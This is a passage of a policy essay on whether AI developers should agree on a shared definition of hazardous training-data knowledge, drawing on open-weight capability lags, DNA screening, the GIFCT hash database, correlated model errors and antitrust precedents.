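The lag in cyberattacks seems to be somewhat longer. In July 2026 AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 also got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier, in a simulated attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. In 2025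 it measured gaps of six to ten months.

It is unclear whether the gap is still narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in cyber, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so a longer lag in the later figure doesn't prove that the gap widened. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in CAISI's cyber tests since early 2025, and suggests that distillation (training on another model's answers) may help explain Kimi K3's gap.

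Estimates of how far open models lag in general ability may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applies to Epoch AI's figure, the lag would be nearly eight months instead of four. The analysis also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because people who run them on Chinese models may use outside hosting companies that degrade the models' performance.

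There is much less evidence for biology. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on its cyber and biology tasks, but AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its own cyber results. A lag in months may also mean less in biology, where a test of a model's answers is weak evidence of whether someone could do the work in a laboratory.

If closed developers agree on a boundary, their agreement protects people from a determined user only for as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Suppose the closed developers all remove a topic that only a model as capable as January's best could help someone use. If an open-weight developer leaves the topic in, and the lag is four to seven months, a downloadable model with both the knowledge and the ability will appear between May and August. If today's open-weight models can already help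 with a topic, the agreement gains no time, and a downloadable model immediately becomes the best one available for that topic.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with the strongest closed models can find and fix weaknesses. A few months is useful in software because a company can write and distribute a patch in that time, but even there the advantage is shrinking. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The same few months would help biological defenders less, because a new vaccine usually takes much longer than a patch.

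Open-weight developers could join an agreement, and Moonshot AI's decision to remove cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that at least one sees a reason to restrict its models. Z.ai has taken a different approach. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it offered to scan open-source software for bugs. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the files were public. The Next Web reports that the company published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

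Some people in the industry think restricting open models would do more harm than good. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one AI attack can stop millions more, and his company relied on GLM-5.2 for its own defence. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Papadatos is more convincing on biology, where defenders can't distribute a fix as quickly as a software company can. For ordinary security work, the Hugging Face case supports Delangue.

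Even if an open-weight developer removed every agreed topic, the protection would be limited, because retraining can cheaply restore the missing knowledge, at least in fairly small models. Still, finding suitable data and retraining a model is harder than downloading one that already has the knowledge.

### Whether a developer may follow a looser rival

A developer with a strict boundary loses customers to looser rivals, and the intersection rule gives it an excuse to loosen its boundary too. Most of the topics that D removed are available from E or F, so restoring those topics would teach nothing new to a person who already used all three models.

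Suppose all three developers reason this way. D restores 25 topics, E restores 20 and F restores 15, until each removes only the common 15. People who switch freely notice no difference, but the removals no longer stop people who use one model and give up easily. Then G enters with a model that lacks only 12 of the 15, and the others restore the remaining 3. Only G released topics that users could not already find elsewhere, but D now removes 12 topics instead of 40.

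A company's own rules allow this if they use a moving baseline, which counts only the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. D's reasoning fails under a fixed baseline, which keeps the acceptable risk where it stood on one date.

According to a June 2025 survey by the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic measured a model's abilities against a fixed baseline but could reconsider its safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones, in which case it promised to press for regulation. Microsoft included open-weight models among the existing tools it compared its models with, and Meta included rival frontier models. Under Microsoft's and Meta's rules, each capable open-weight release could raise the level of ability that the company treats as normal.

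OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to stay stricter than the rival whose behaviour prompted a change, but they could still loosen their own rules a lot. In the example, D could go down to 31 removed topics in response to F's 30, or to 1 if G removed none. OpenAI's other condition, that the overall risk must not rise meaningfully, is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could argue that the risk has not changed if the same knowledge is available elsewhere. The Forum's survey does not report any company using its clause.

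Google wrote that the "social value" of some of its measures "is significantly reduced if not broadly applied". The intersection rule leads to the same conclusion for a user who can switch freely. The Forum suggests that each company commit to being at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information for others to check. This would stop one company from falling behind the rest, but the whole industry could still loosen together. A written common boundary would make that harder, since the companies would have to change the document openly.

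### The precedent of DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order have faced the same problem for two decades. Some of the sequences customers request come from dangerous pathogens, and a customer refused by one company can order from another that screens less strictly. In 2005 the magazine *New Scientist* asked gene synthesis firms whether they screened orders for such sequences. Of the 12 that replied, 5 said they screened every order, 4 screened some and 3 screened none.

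In 2009 several large firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a Harmonized Screening Protocol. Members compare every order with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens, check who the customer is and keep records. The protocol sets a common minimum, and members can screen more strictly if they wish. The consortium has since revised it. The consortium estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity.

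The remaining 20% matters even though most ordinary orders are screened, because a person with a dangerous order needs only one firm that will fill it. Screening also takes time and money, so firms outside the consortium can be cheaper and faster, just as a model that refuses less is more convenient.

In 2024 Kevin Esvelt's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that it had ordered genetic material from the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 providers. Of these, 36 filled the order, including consortium members that had agreed to screen. This was one experiment with one virus, and most of the providers had no legal duty to refuse. But it shows that firms can share a written protocol and still fail to stop the orders it is meant to catch, a failure nobody could have found by reading the protocol or counting the members. The equivalent for AI developers would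 be sharing a definition of hazardous knowledge but having filters that don't work well enough.

AI developers would find a common minimum standard harder to enforce than DNA firms do. A DNA firm ships a physical product to an address, so it can investigate a suspicious customer before sending anything. An open-weight developer publishes its model files once and has no orders to check. The nearest equivalent in biology is the benchtop synthesiser, a machine that lets a laboratory make its own DNA, but even then the manufacturer can build in screening.

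Governments have also tried to give firms a financial reason to screen orders. A 2024 US framework told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen, so firms that didn't screen risked losing those customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Public agencies could similarly buy AI services only from developers that kept to a common boundary. That would partly make up for the customers those developers lose by being strict, though anyone could still download an open-weight model.

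## What is lost when every developer uses the same definition

A shared definition would close many of the gaps that users can find by switching models, but developers would also share its mistakes. If it omits a dangerous topic, every model that follows it may contain knowledge of that topic. If it wrongly covers a harmless topic, researchers have no other model to turn to.

### How often five developers miss the same item

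Suppose five developers each try to remove a dangerous item, such as a laboratory protocol, and each has a 10% chance of missing it. If they use separate definitions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

If the five developers instead share one definition, also with a 0.1 probability of missing the item, then all five miss it with probability 0.1 and otherwise none does.

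A user who can try all five models needs only one that still contains the item. The probability of finding one is 0.41 under separate definitions and 0.1 under a shared one. The shared definition would protect worse against people who switch models only if it were more than four times as error-prone as the developers' own.

A user tied to one model, perhaps because an employer pays for it, has a 0.1 probability of finding the item under either arrangement. The arrangements differ in how many people have access at the same time. With separate definitions, nobody has access about six times out of ten, and usually only one or two developers' customers do the rest of the time. With a shared definition, nobody has access nine times out of ten, and everybody does the tenth time. The figure of 0.00001 therefore matters most if users can't switch models and a failure everywhere at once would be much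 worse than several smaller ones. If harm rises in proportion to the number of people with access, the two arrangements are equally risky for these users.

Separate definitions also make mistakes easier to find. If one developer has missed an item, there is a 0.9999 probability that at least one of the other four has caught it, so anyone who asked all five models about it would probably notice that their responses differ. If a shared definition missed the item, all five models would answer, and comparing their responses would not expose the mistake.

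In the calculation, the definition is the only source of error. Developers who shared a definition but built their own filters would still miss different documents. A definition written jointly with outside specialists might also have an error rate below 0.1.

### Harmless knowledge removed by mistake

For harmless knowledge, the effect is reversed, and separate definitions preserve more access. Suppose each developer wrongly removes a harmless item with probability 0.1. A researcher who can use all five models then loses the item only if all five developers removed it. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 dangerous items and 1,000 harmless ones.

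| | Five separate definitions | One shared definition |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous items available to someone who uses all five models | 410 | 100 |
| Dangerous items available to someone who uses one model | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless items unavailable to someone who uses all five models | 0.01 | 100 |
| Harmless items unavailable to someone who uses one model | 100 | 100 |

For people who switch, a shared definition blocks 310 more dangerous items and 100 more harmless ones. The harmless losses would be larger in practice, because there is far more ordinary biology than weapons knowledge. With 100 harmless items near the line for every dangerous one, the shared definition would block 10,000 more harmless items, or about 32 for each additional dangerous one. Someone who thinks a weapons protocol could help kill thousands of people will accept that loss, but someone who doubts that a chatbot adds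 much to an attacker's chances will not. The evidence on how much a chatbot adds is still weak.

The table probably overstates how much switching models helps researchers. A researcher has to notice that something is missing before switching, and a model trained without a subject may give a confident wrong answer, as the filtered model did when it called bone cysts bacteria. A refusal is easier to notice, so switching helps more when a model refuses too much than when its developer has removed too much knowledge from it.

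### Whether separate developers make separate mistakes

The figure of 0.00001 depends on errors being independent. Software engineers once relied on the same assumption in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will almost never be wrong.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested this with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and the researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests.

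The researchers then ran every program on the same million tests. The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests, a tenth as many. Three or more programs failed together on 704 tests, compared with fewer than one expected.

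About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. Four of the 27 programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. These mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem, and programmers at both universities made them. Knight and Leveson also suggested that ordinary testing catches the slips only one person makes, so shared faults make up a larger proportion of those that remain.

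The same could happen with filters for hazardous knowledge. A developer that left a famous pathogen off its keyword list would probably notice during testing. But a paper that becomes dangerous only in combination with three others is hard for anyone to classify, so several developers could easily miss it.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. In the original paper, which covered one small program, Knight and Leveson wrote that their result did not mean the technique should never be used.

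In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the 1986 specification, five coding tools and 23 models from several companies, and accepted 48 programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding tools, 87 failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was to draw the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle enclosing them.

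Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, mostly by outvoting unusual mistakes. One program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting could not prevent those 419 failures in groups where most members shared the same mistake.

Variety would help AI developers less than it helped these programs, because nobody combines the developers' models by majority vote. A determined user can try several models and take the most permissive answer. Separate definitions reduce errors only if someone compares the models and tells the developers what they missed.

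### How similar language models' errors are

There is also evidence that language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. For a set of 349 models and questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

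Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. This suggests that boundaries drawn separately by frontier developers, whose models are the most accurate, may still share many of the same errors. The figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because a badly written question can lead every model to the same wrong answer.

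Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. With language models, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% may include correct agreement as well as shared error. Still, if every developer used a language model to decide what to remove, they could all remove the same harmless topic.

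*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar results for predictions. It compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean identical patterns of error. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Asking all three models was therefore only slightly more informative than asking one.

These studies matter here because developers use language models to build their filters, as Anthropic and *Deep Ignorance* did. Developers can therefore acquire the same blind spots from their tools without agreeing on a definition. The unnamed theme on which nearly every company's models failed in BioTIER looks like one of these blind spots. None of the studies measured what developers remove from training data.

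The calculation can allow for this. Suppose half of each developer's misses come from a cause that affects all five, such as a test they all rely on, and the rest are independent. Each developer still misses an item with probability 0.1, and at least one misses it with probability 0.28. All five miss it with probability 0.05, up from 0.00001 when all misses are independent. That is half the risk under a shared definition. Someone who switches between developers can still find nearly three times as many dangerous items as under a shared definition.

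So correlated errors remove most of the protection that separate definitions offer against every developer missing the same item, while leaving many of the gaps that users exploit by switching developers. A researcher who switches would lose access to 50 harmless items in 1,000, compared with almost none if errors were independent and 100 under a shared definition. Nobody has measured the real correlation for removal boundaries, and "half" is only an illustration, but even a modest common cause would make the 0.00001 estimate far too low.

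### When a better rule gives worse results

A common definition written by the best specialists might make fewer mistakes than separate ones, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that greater accuracy is not always enough to make a shared method better. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both.

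Suppose two firms are hiring from the same pool, and each can rank candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own evaluators. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the second name on the list. If both use their own evaluators, the second firm has an independent ranking, and its favourite is often still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how the rankings behave, there is a range of cases in which the independent ranking helps more than the algorithm's extra accuracy. Each firm still does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up worse off than if both had used their own evaluators.

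The theorem doesn't transfer directly to hazardous knowledge, because it depends on firms competing for the same candidates. A candidate chosen by one firm is no longer available to the other, but a topic removed by one developer can still be removed by others. The theorem is still a reason not to assume that everyone should adopt a shared definition just because it is more accurate than any single developer's. Suppose the shared definition in the table wrongly removed only 5% of harmless items, half the rate of each developer's own. A researcher who switches between developers would still lose 50 items in 1,000, instead of 0.01 with separate definitions.

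Later work on hiring is less pessimistic. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the losses in a related kind of market when firms rely on the same advice, and concludes that the practice "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare", though it leaves several other models of monoculture open. The dispute is about the total quality of the people hired, which is a poor stand-in for a risk that comes mostly from rare disasters.

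### DNA-screening tools that shared a weakness

The DNA synthesis industry had the variety that supporters of separate boundaries want. Its firms follow a common screening protocol, but several companies sell the software that checks customers' orders. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, tested whether that software would recognise dangerous proteins after an AI tool had altered their sequences.

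Researchers created more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands got through. The companies had built their products separately, but, as *The Paraphrase Project* explains, screening methods are not necessarily designed to detect engineered sequences. A refusal by one system did not guarantee that the others would refuse, and buying a different product would not have fixed the weakness.

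The researchers then worked with the four companies to repair the tools. GlobalSpec reports that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The remaining risk is hard to judge because the variants were computer predictions, and it is unclear how the actual proteins would behave.

This case is evidence against the idea that separate development protects an industry from common failures, but the companies repaired the weakness without merging their products. They needed a team that could test all four products on the same sequences and a way to share the fix. AI developers could copy that arrangement by letting an outside team run one set of hazardous documents through every company's filter and tell each company what it had missed.

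AI developers would find this harder than the screening companies did. The screening companies roughly agreed on the target, since they were all looking for sequences from known dangerous proteins. If one AI developer's filter let a virology paper through, that might be a mistake or a deliberate choice. The outside team would have to settle which it was before calling it a miss, and for that it would need at least a partial common definition. Misses would also be harder to fix, because a software company can update its screening tool for the next order, while a language model keeps what it learned until its developer trains it again.

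### A shared list of terrorist content

Social media companies have gone further than DNA firms by sharing a list of individual items. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which several large platforms founded, runs a database of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of images, videos and documents. A member that finds terrorist material can add its hash, and other members can then check their platforms for the same file. Companies announced the database in 2016, after terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels led European legislators to threaten regulation.

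At the end of 2024, GIFCT's shared database contained about 2.3 million hashes representing some 408,000 distinct items, and GIFCT had 33 member platforms (GIFCT, 2025). *Our Impact in 2025* (GIFCT, 2026) lists seven new members, including Anthropic, so at least one frontier AI developer already belongs to an industry body that shares a list of dangerous content.

In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020), the legal scholar evelyn douek argues that a shared database of terrorist content can multiply errors. If one platform mistakenly adds an image, the other members are much more likely to remove it too, whereas without the database the mistake would stay on one service. Outsiders could not see what was in the database or who had added an item, and no independent body had an established way to check or challenge the entries. A person whose post disappeared would struggle to find out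 which company had made the mistake.

She also describes an earlier case in which one wrong entry had much wider effects than anyone intended. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, added a rock band's album cover to its list of child abuse images. Internet providers that relied on the list blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most British users could no longer edit any page on Wikipedia.

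GIFCT answers part of the criticism by pointing out that adding a hash doesn't remove any content, because each member decides under its own rules what to do with a match. Douek had anticipated this reply, arguing that small companies lack the staff to check entries one by one, so in practice they accept the larger companies' decisions. GIFCT's figures partly support her. Members can record whether they agree with an entry, but by the end of 2024 they had done so for only about 2% of hashes. Most of those comments agreed with the entry, though members may comment mainly on entries they have already decided to use.

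The database has also become broader. It originally covered only groups on a United Nations sanctions list. In 2019 members added material from attackers who film their violence, and after a review in 2021 they added manifestos and branded propaganda. About 91% of the hashes now have a label for the type of behaviour. Three quarters of those labels are for "glorification of terrorist acts", a category that Douek calls notoriously vague. Only about 5% are for recruitment and instruction, the category closest to hazardous knowledge. A shared list can therefore fill up with the kind of material members are least likely to agree on.

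GIFCT has changed since 2020. It publishes the categories it uses, and outside researchers from a terrorism research consortium led a working group on the database's accuracy and transparency. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* says the organization would carry out the group's recommendations in 2025.

Douek does not oppose all cooperation, and one of her examples shows how a shared list can reduce wrongful removal. JustPaste.it, a content-sharing site run by one man in Poland, became popular with supporters of Islamic State. He couldn't read Arabic well enough to judge the posts, and one option was to remove everything in Arabic. Joining GIFCT gave him a more precise tool. A small AI developer without virologists is in a similar position, and without a shared definition it might delete every document that mentions a pathogen.

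Douek thinks cooperation is easiest to justify when the content is illegal, the category is easy to define, and small companies can't build the tools themselves. She thinks platforms should make and defend their own decisions about legal but disputed content. Instructions for obtaining live high-risk pathogens are fairly close to her easy cases, although they are not always illegal. General methods of virus engineering are much closer to the disputed cases, because scientists publish and teach them. By her reasoning, the case for a common definition is strong for a small part of biology and weak for most dual-use biology.

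An error in a definition of hazardous knowledge would also be harder to correct than an error in GIFCT's database. A hash normally matches copies of one file, but a definition covers a subject, so a single wrong entry could remove thousands of documents. People can complain when their video disappears, but scientists have no way of knowing that a filter removed their papers from a training set. If a shared list leaked, attackers could learn what every developer looks for, and so what they all overlook.

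### What developers learn by drawing different lines

When developers use different definitions, researchers may be able to learn which one works. If one company removes only material on acquiring pathogens and another also removes virus engineering, researchers can later compare how well the two models handle ordinary biology. A shared definition would prevent that comparison. Douek makes a related point about platforms, whose uniform rules can make it seem that each company reached the same conclusion independently when all of them are applying one decision.

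In Anthropic's filtering experiment, the classifier with the best test score did worse in practice. The researchers noticed because they trained several models with different filters. If the whole industry had adopted one filter because of its test score, every developer could have made the same error, with no differently filtered models for comparison. But Anthropic made its comparison within one company, which suggests that developers could agree on a definition and still test alternatives on small models before each revision.

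Claude models often refuse conceptual questions that recent OpenAI and Google models answer, so the companies have in effect been running different policies side by side. Experiments of this kind measure the harm to legitimate users much better than the benefits. BioTIER counts the harmless questions that a strict model refuses, and researchers can run similar tests on models after filtering. Nobody can easily measure how many attacks a boundary prevented, because serious attempts are rare, most people who make one hide it, and a person who gave up after a refusal leaves little trace. After months of different policies, outsiders know roughly how much Claude's extra strictness hinders legitimate users but have no evidence on whether it stopped any attackers.

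Developers also publish too little for others to learn much from them. The main exception is the developers of biological models, who named the groups of viruses they left out, so other researchers could test similar exclusions. No comparable record exists for commercial language models.

A company that publishes what it removes also takes a risk that its competitors avoid. In 2019 Twitter, Facebook and Google removed accounts that they linked to a Chinese campaign against protesters in Hong Kong. Only Twitter released its data, and researchers soon found innocent accounts among those it had removed. Douek notes that Twitter received most of the criticism, although the other companies had disclosed less. An AI developer that published its removal boundary first would invite the same criticism, because biologists could list the harmless papers it had deleted and security researchers could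 list the dangerous ones it had missed.

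## What competition law lets rival developers agree on

A shared definition of hazardous knowledge would be an agreement between competitors, which regulators and courts view with suspicion. The legal risk depends on what the companies promise one another. Developers who jointly pay virologists to draft a definition run little risk, but developers who promise never to be stricter than the shared definition could face cartel fines. No court has yet ruled on an agreement about what knowledge AI models may contain, so lawyers have to reason from cases about engineers, electrical tubing and diesel cars.

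### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main US law on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would ban all contracts, because every contract restrains the people who sign it. Courts therefore apply it only to unreasonable restraints, and they have two main ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

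Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement because of its type, without considering whether it did harm or the companies meant well. Judges reserve this rule for agreements that almost always hurt customers, chiefly those that fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. Under the rule of reason, the court studies the market and weighs the agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. Felstead (*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025) notes that US courts decide most antitrust cases under the rule of reason. Courts also use an intermediate "quick look" for agreements whose harm would be obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics.

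Which rule a court applies often decides the case. Once the per se rule applies, a company can argue little except that it never made the agreement. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff has to prove that the agreement harmed competition, which takes economists and years of litigation.

Both rules require an agreement. If Anthropic published a list of the topics it removes and Google independently chose to copy it, neither company would break Section 1, even if every other developer followed. The legal risk begins when each company acts because the others have promised to do the same. But a developer would want that promise, because removing a topic does little to stop users who can switch to a model that still covers it.

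The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, and the Department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private companies can sue too, so a developer can't rely on a sympathetic administration in Washington. A private plaintiff that wins collects three times its losses.

### Danger as a defence

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the precedent that poses the greatest legal risk to a shared definition of hazardous knowledge. The Society's code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to quote a price to a client who had not yet chosen an engineer. If the client insisted on comparing prices, the engineer had to withdraw. When the government sued in 1972, the Society argued that price competition would push engineers towards cheap, hasty designs and endanger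 the public.

The trial judge struck down the rule without deciding whether the Society's prediction was correct, and the Supreme Court agreed that he didn't need to. The Court explained that the rule of reason concerns a restraint's effect on competition, so companies can't defend a restraint with any argument that sounds reasonable. Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so the Court called the Society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

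The argument that a common boundary would stop developers from loosening their limits to keep up with rivals closely resembles the engineers' defence. The engineers also argued that competition rewards carelessness, and that competitors should agree not to compete where it does.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies the decision to proposals for a coordinated pause in AI development and doubts that courts would accept a safety defence. He allows that AI might be different, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't the companies' customers. But harm to non-customers could also weaken the defence, because under the rule of reason courts weigh effects on competition in a market, and someone whom a filter saves from an epidemic may not be a customer in that market.

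The engineers' case still leaves developers some room to agree on shared rules. The Court accepted that ethical rules can promote competition, and it let the Society seek approval for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Justice Blackmun, who agreed with the result, wanted to leave more room for professional rules that restrict competition somewhat but serve an important purpose.

Developers would do better to defend a shared definition by arguing that it helps competition. It could let buyers compare models, give small companies a filter they couldn't build themselves, and persuade hospitals or governments to buy AI services that they now consider too risky. A court could weigh these benefits under the rule of reason. But company emails describing the agreement as a way to stop rivals from competing with less restricted models would undermine the defence.

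### Why a cap on safety differs from a minimum

Regulators have twice accused carmakers of agreeing to limit how well they cleaned exhaust fumes. In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 the companies had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies had presented their cooperation, which included sharing patents, as a joint effort against smog, but the government said they had used it to make sure none of them moved ahead of the others.

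The companies settled later that year without admitting wrongdoing. The court-enforceable settlement, called a consent decree, barred them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The case never went to trial, so it set no binding precedent and the allegations remained unproven.

The European case went further. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution sold as AdBlue. Using more of it cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. According to EUbusiness, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche) discussed AdBlue cleaning at regular technical meetings, where they agreed on tank sizes and signalled to one another that none would clean more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Competition Intelligence's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875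 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning* (2021) dates the collusion from June 2009 to October 2014.

The European Commission fined the companies €875 million in July 2021. Volkswagen's share was about €500 million and BMW's about €375 million, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* notes that the Commission had never before treated collusion to limit technical development as a cartel. Partly for that reason, the Commission cut every company's fine by 20%.

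The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation, including a standard filler neck for AdBlue, discussions of quality standards for the fluid, and joint development of dosing software (Reed Smith, 2021). It also dropped a charge about filters for petrol cars because it lacked evidence. So the companies could lawfully share parts and tools, but they could not agree to limit how clean their cars would be.

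If an agreed list of hazardous topics is a cap on what developers remove, it stops them from competing to be safer, while a minimum still lets them compete. Suppose three developers agree on a list of 35 topics. The first already removes those 35 and five others, the second removes exactly those 35, and the third removes only 30 of them. If the list is a minimum, the third has to remove five more topics, and the first can keep removing its extra five and advertise that it does. If the list is a cap, the first has to restore five topics, and the third changes nothing.

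A minimum standard for removing hazardous knowledge still restricts competition. Some customers want a model that knows more virology, and under a binding minimum no participating developer would sell them one. Courts usually tolerate this in safety standards because a standard can also help buyers by guaranteeing quality and making products comparable. A cap on removal has no such benefit. Developers might defend one as a way to avoid removing too much biology, but each can already remove less from its own model without a promise from its rivals.

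A technical detail can also turn a minimum into a cap. Tank size determined how much urea a car could use, and a filter's cut-off score similarly determines how much it excludes. If developers agreed to run the same classifier at exactly the same cut-off and add no exclusions of their own, they would be setting a maximum as well as a minimum. An agreement on hazardous knowledge should therefore let members go further than it requires, as the DNA firms' screening protocol does.

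### Who votes on the standard

Even a genuine minimum can break the law if the companies that write it use it against a competitor. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), about electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through a building. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, writes an electrical wiring code that many state and local governments adopt as law. Many insurers won't cover buildings that depart from it.

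The National Electrical Code allowed steel conduit, and in 1980 a maker of plastic conduit proposed adding its product. One of the National Fire Protection Association's expert panels approved the proposal, but the members attending the annual meeting had the final vote. Steel interests recruited 230 people to join the Association and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote. Few of the recruits had the technical documents needed to follow the discussion. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

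A jury found under the rule of reason that the leading steel producer had unreasonably restrained trade, and set damages at $3.8 million before trebling. The producer claimed immunity because companies may lobby governments together and many governments adopt the code. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, holding that a company with a financial interest has no such immunity when it helps make the decisions of a private standards body whose members compete or trade with one another. The Court did not review the jury's finding that the conduct was illegal, so that finding stood.

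The steel producer had broken none of the Association's rules, and the jury found that it acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. The worry had some scientific basis, since burning plastic might release toxic fumes in a high-rise building. The Association later approved the product for buildings of fewer than three storeys and then, in its 1987 code, for all buildings.

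A similar mixture of motives could affect a definition of hazardous knowledge. Companies that run their models on their own servers have sound reasons to worry about open-weight models, but they would also gain customers if a standard made those models unacceptable. If such companies held most of the votes and adopted a rule that only models on private servers could satisfy, a court might find it hard to separate the safety judgement from the commercial one. An open-weight developer would then have an argument much like the plastic manufacturer's.

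The Court also explained that courts accept private safety standards when they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedures stop interested members from biasing the result. Developers could therefore submit evidence and leave the vote to virologists and security specialists who have no stake in any AI company. In a dissent joined by Justice O'Connor, Justice White objected that the ruling would expose people who help write useful safety codes to lawsuits. The majority answered that the ruling covered only participants who had both an economic interest and a say in setting the standard.

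### Seven agreements ranked by risk

Developers could agree on seven things, which carry very different levels of legal risk. The table ranks them from safest to riskiest. The two ends of the ranking are fairly secure, but lawyers could reasonably disagree about the middle.

| What developers agree to do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research a definition together | Low | Everyone stays free to sell any model |
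| Use a shared test set | Low | It measures models without deciding what they contain |
| Publish a voluntary standard | Low to moderate | It can benefit buyers, but rivals may bias it |
| Promise to remove everything on a list | Moderate to high | It limits what customers can buy |
| Exchange plans for future models | High | It lets rivals coordinate without a formal agreement |
| Refuse to deal with firms that don't comply | High | It can drive a competitor out of the market |
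| Promise not to remove more than the list | Very high | It ends competition on safety and does nothing for customers |

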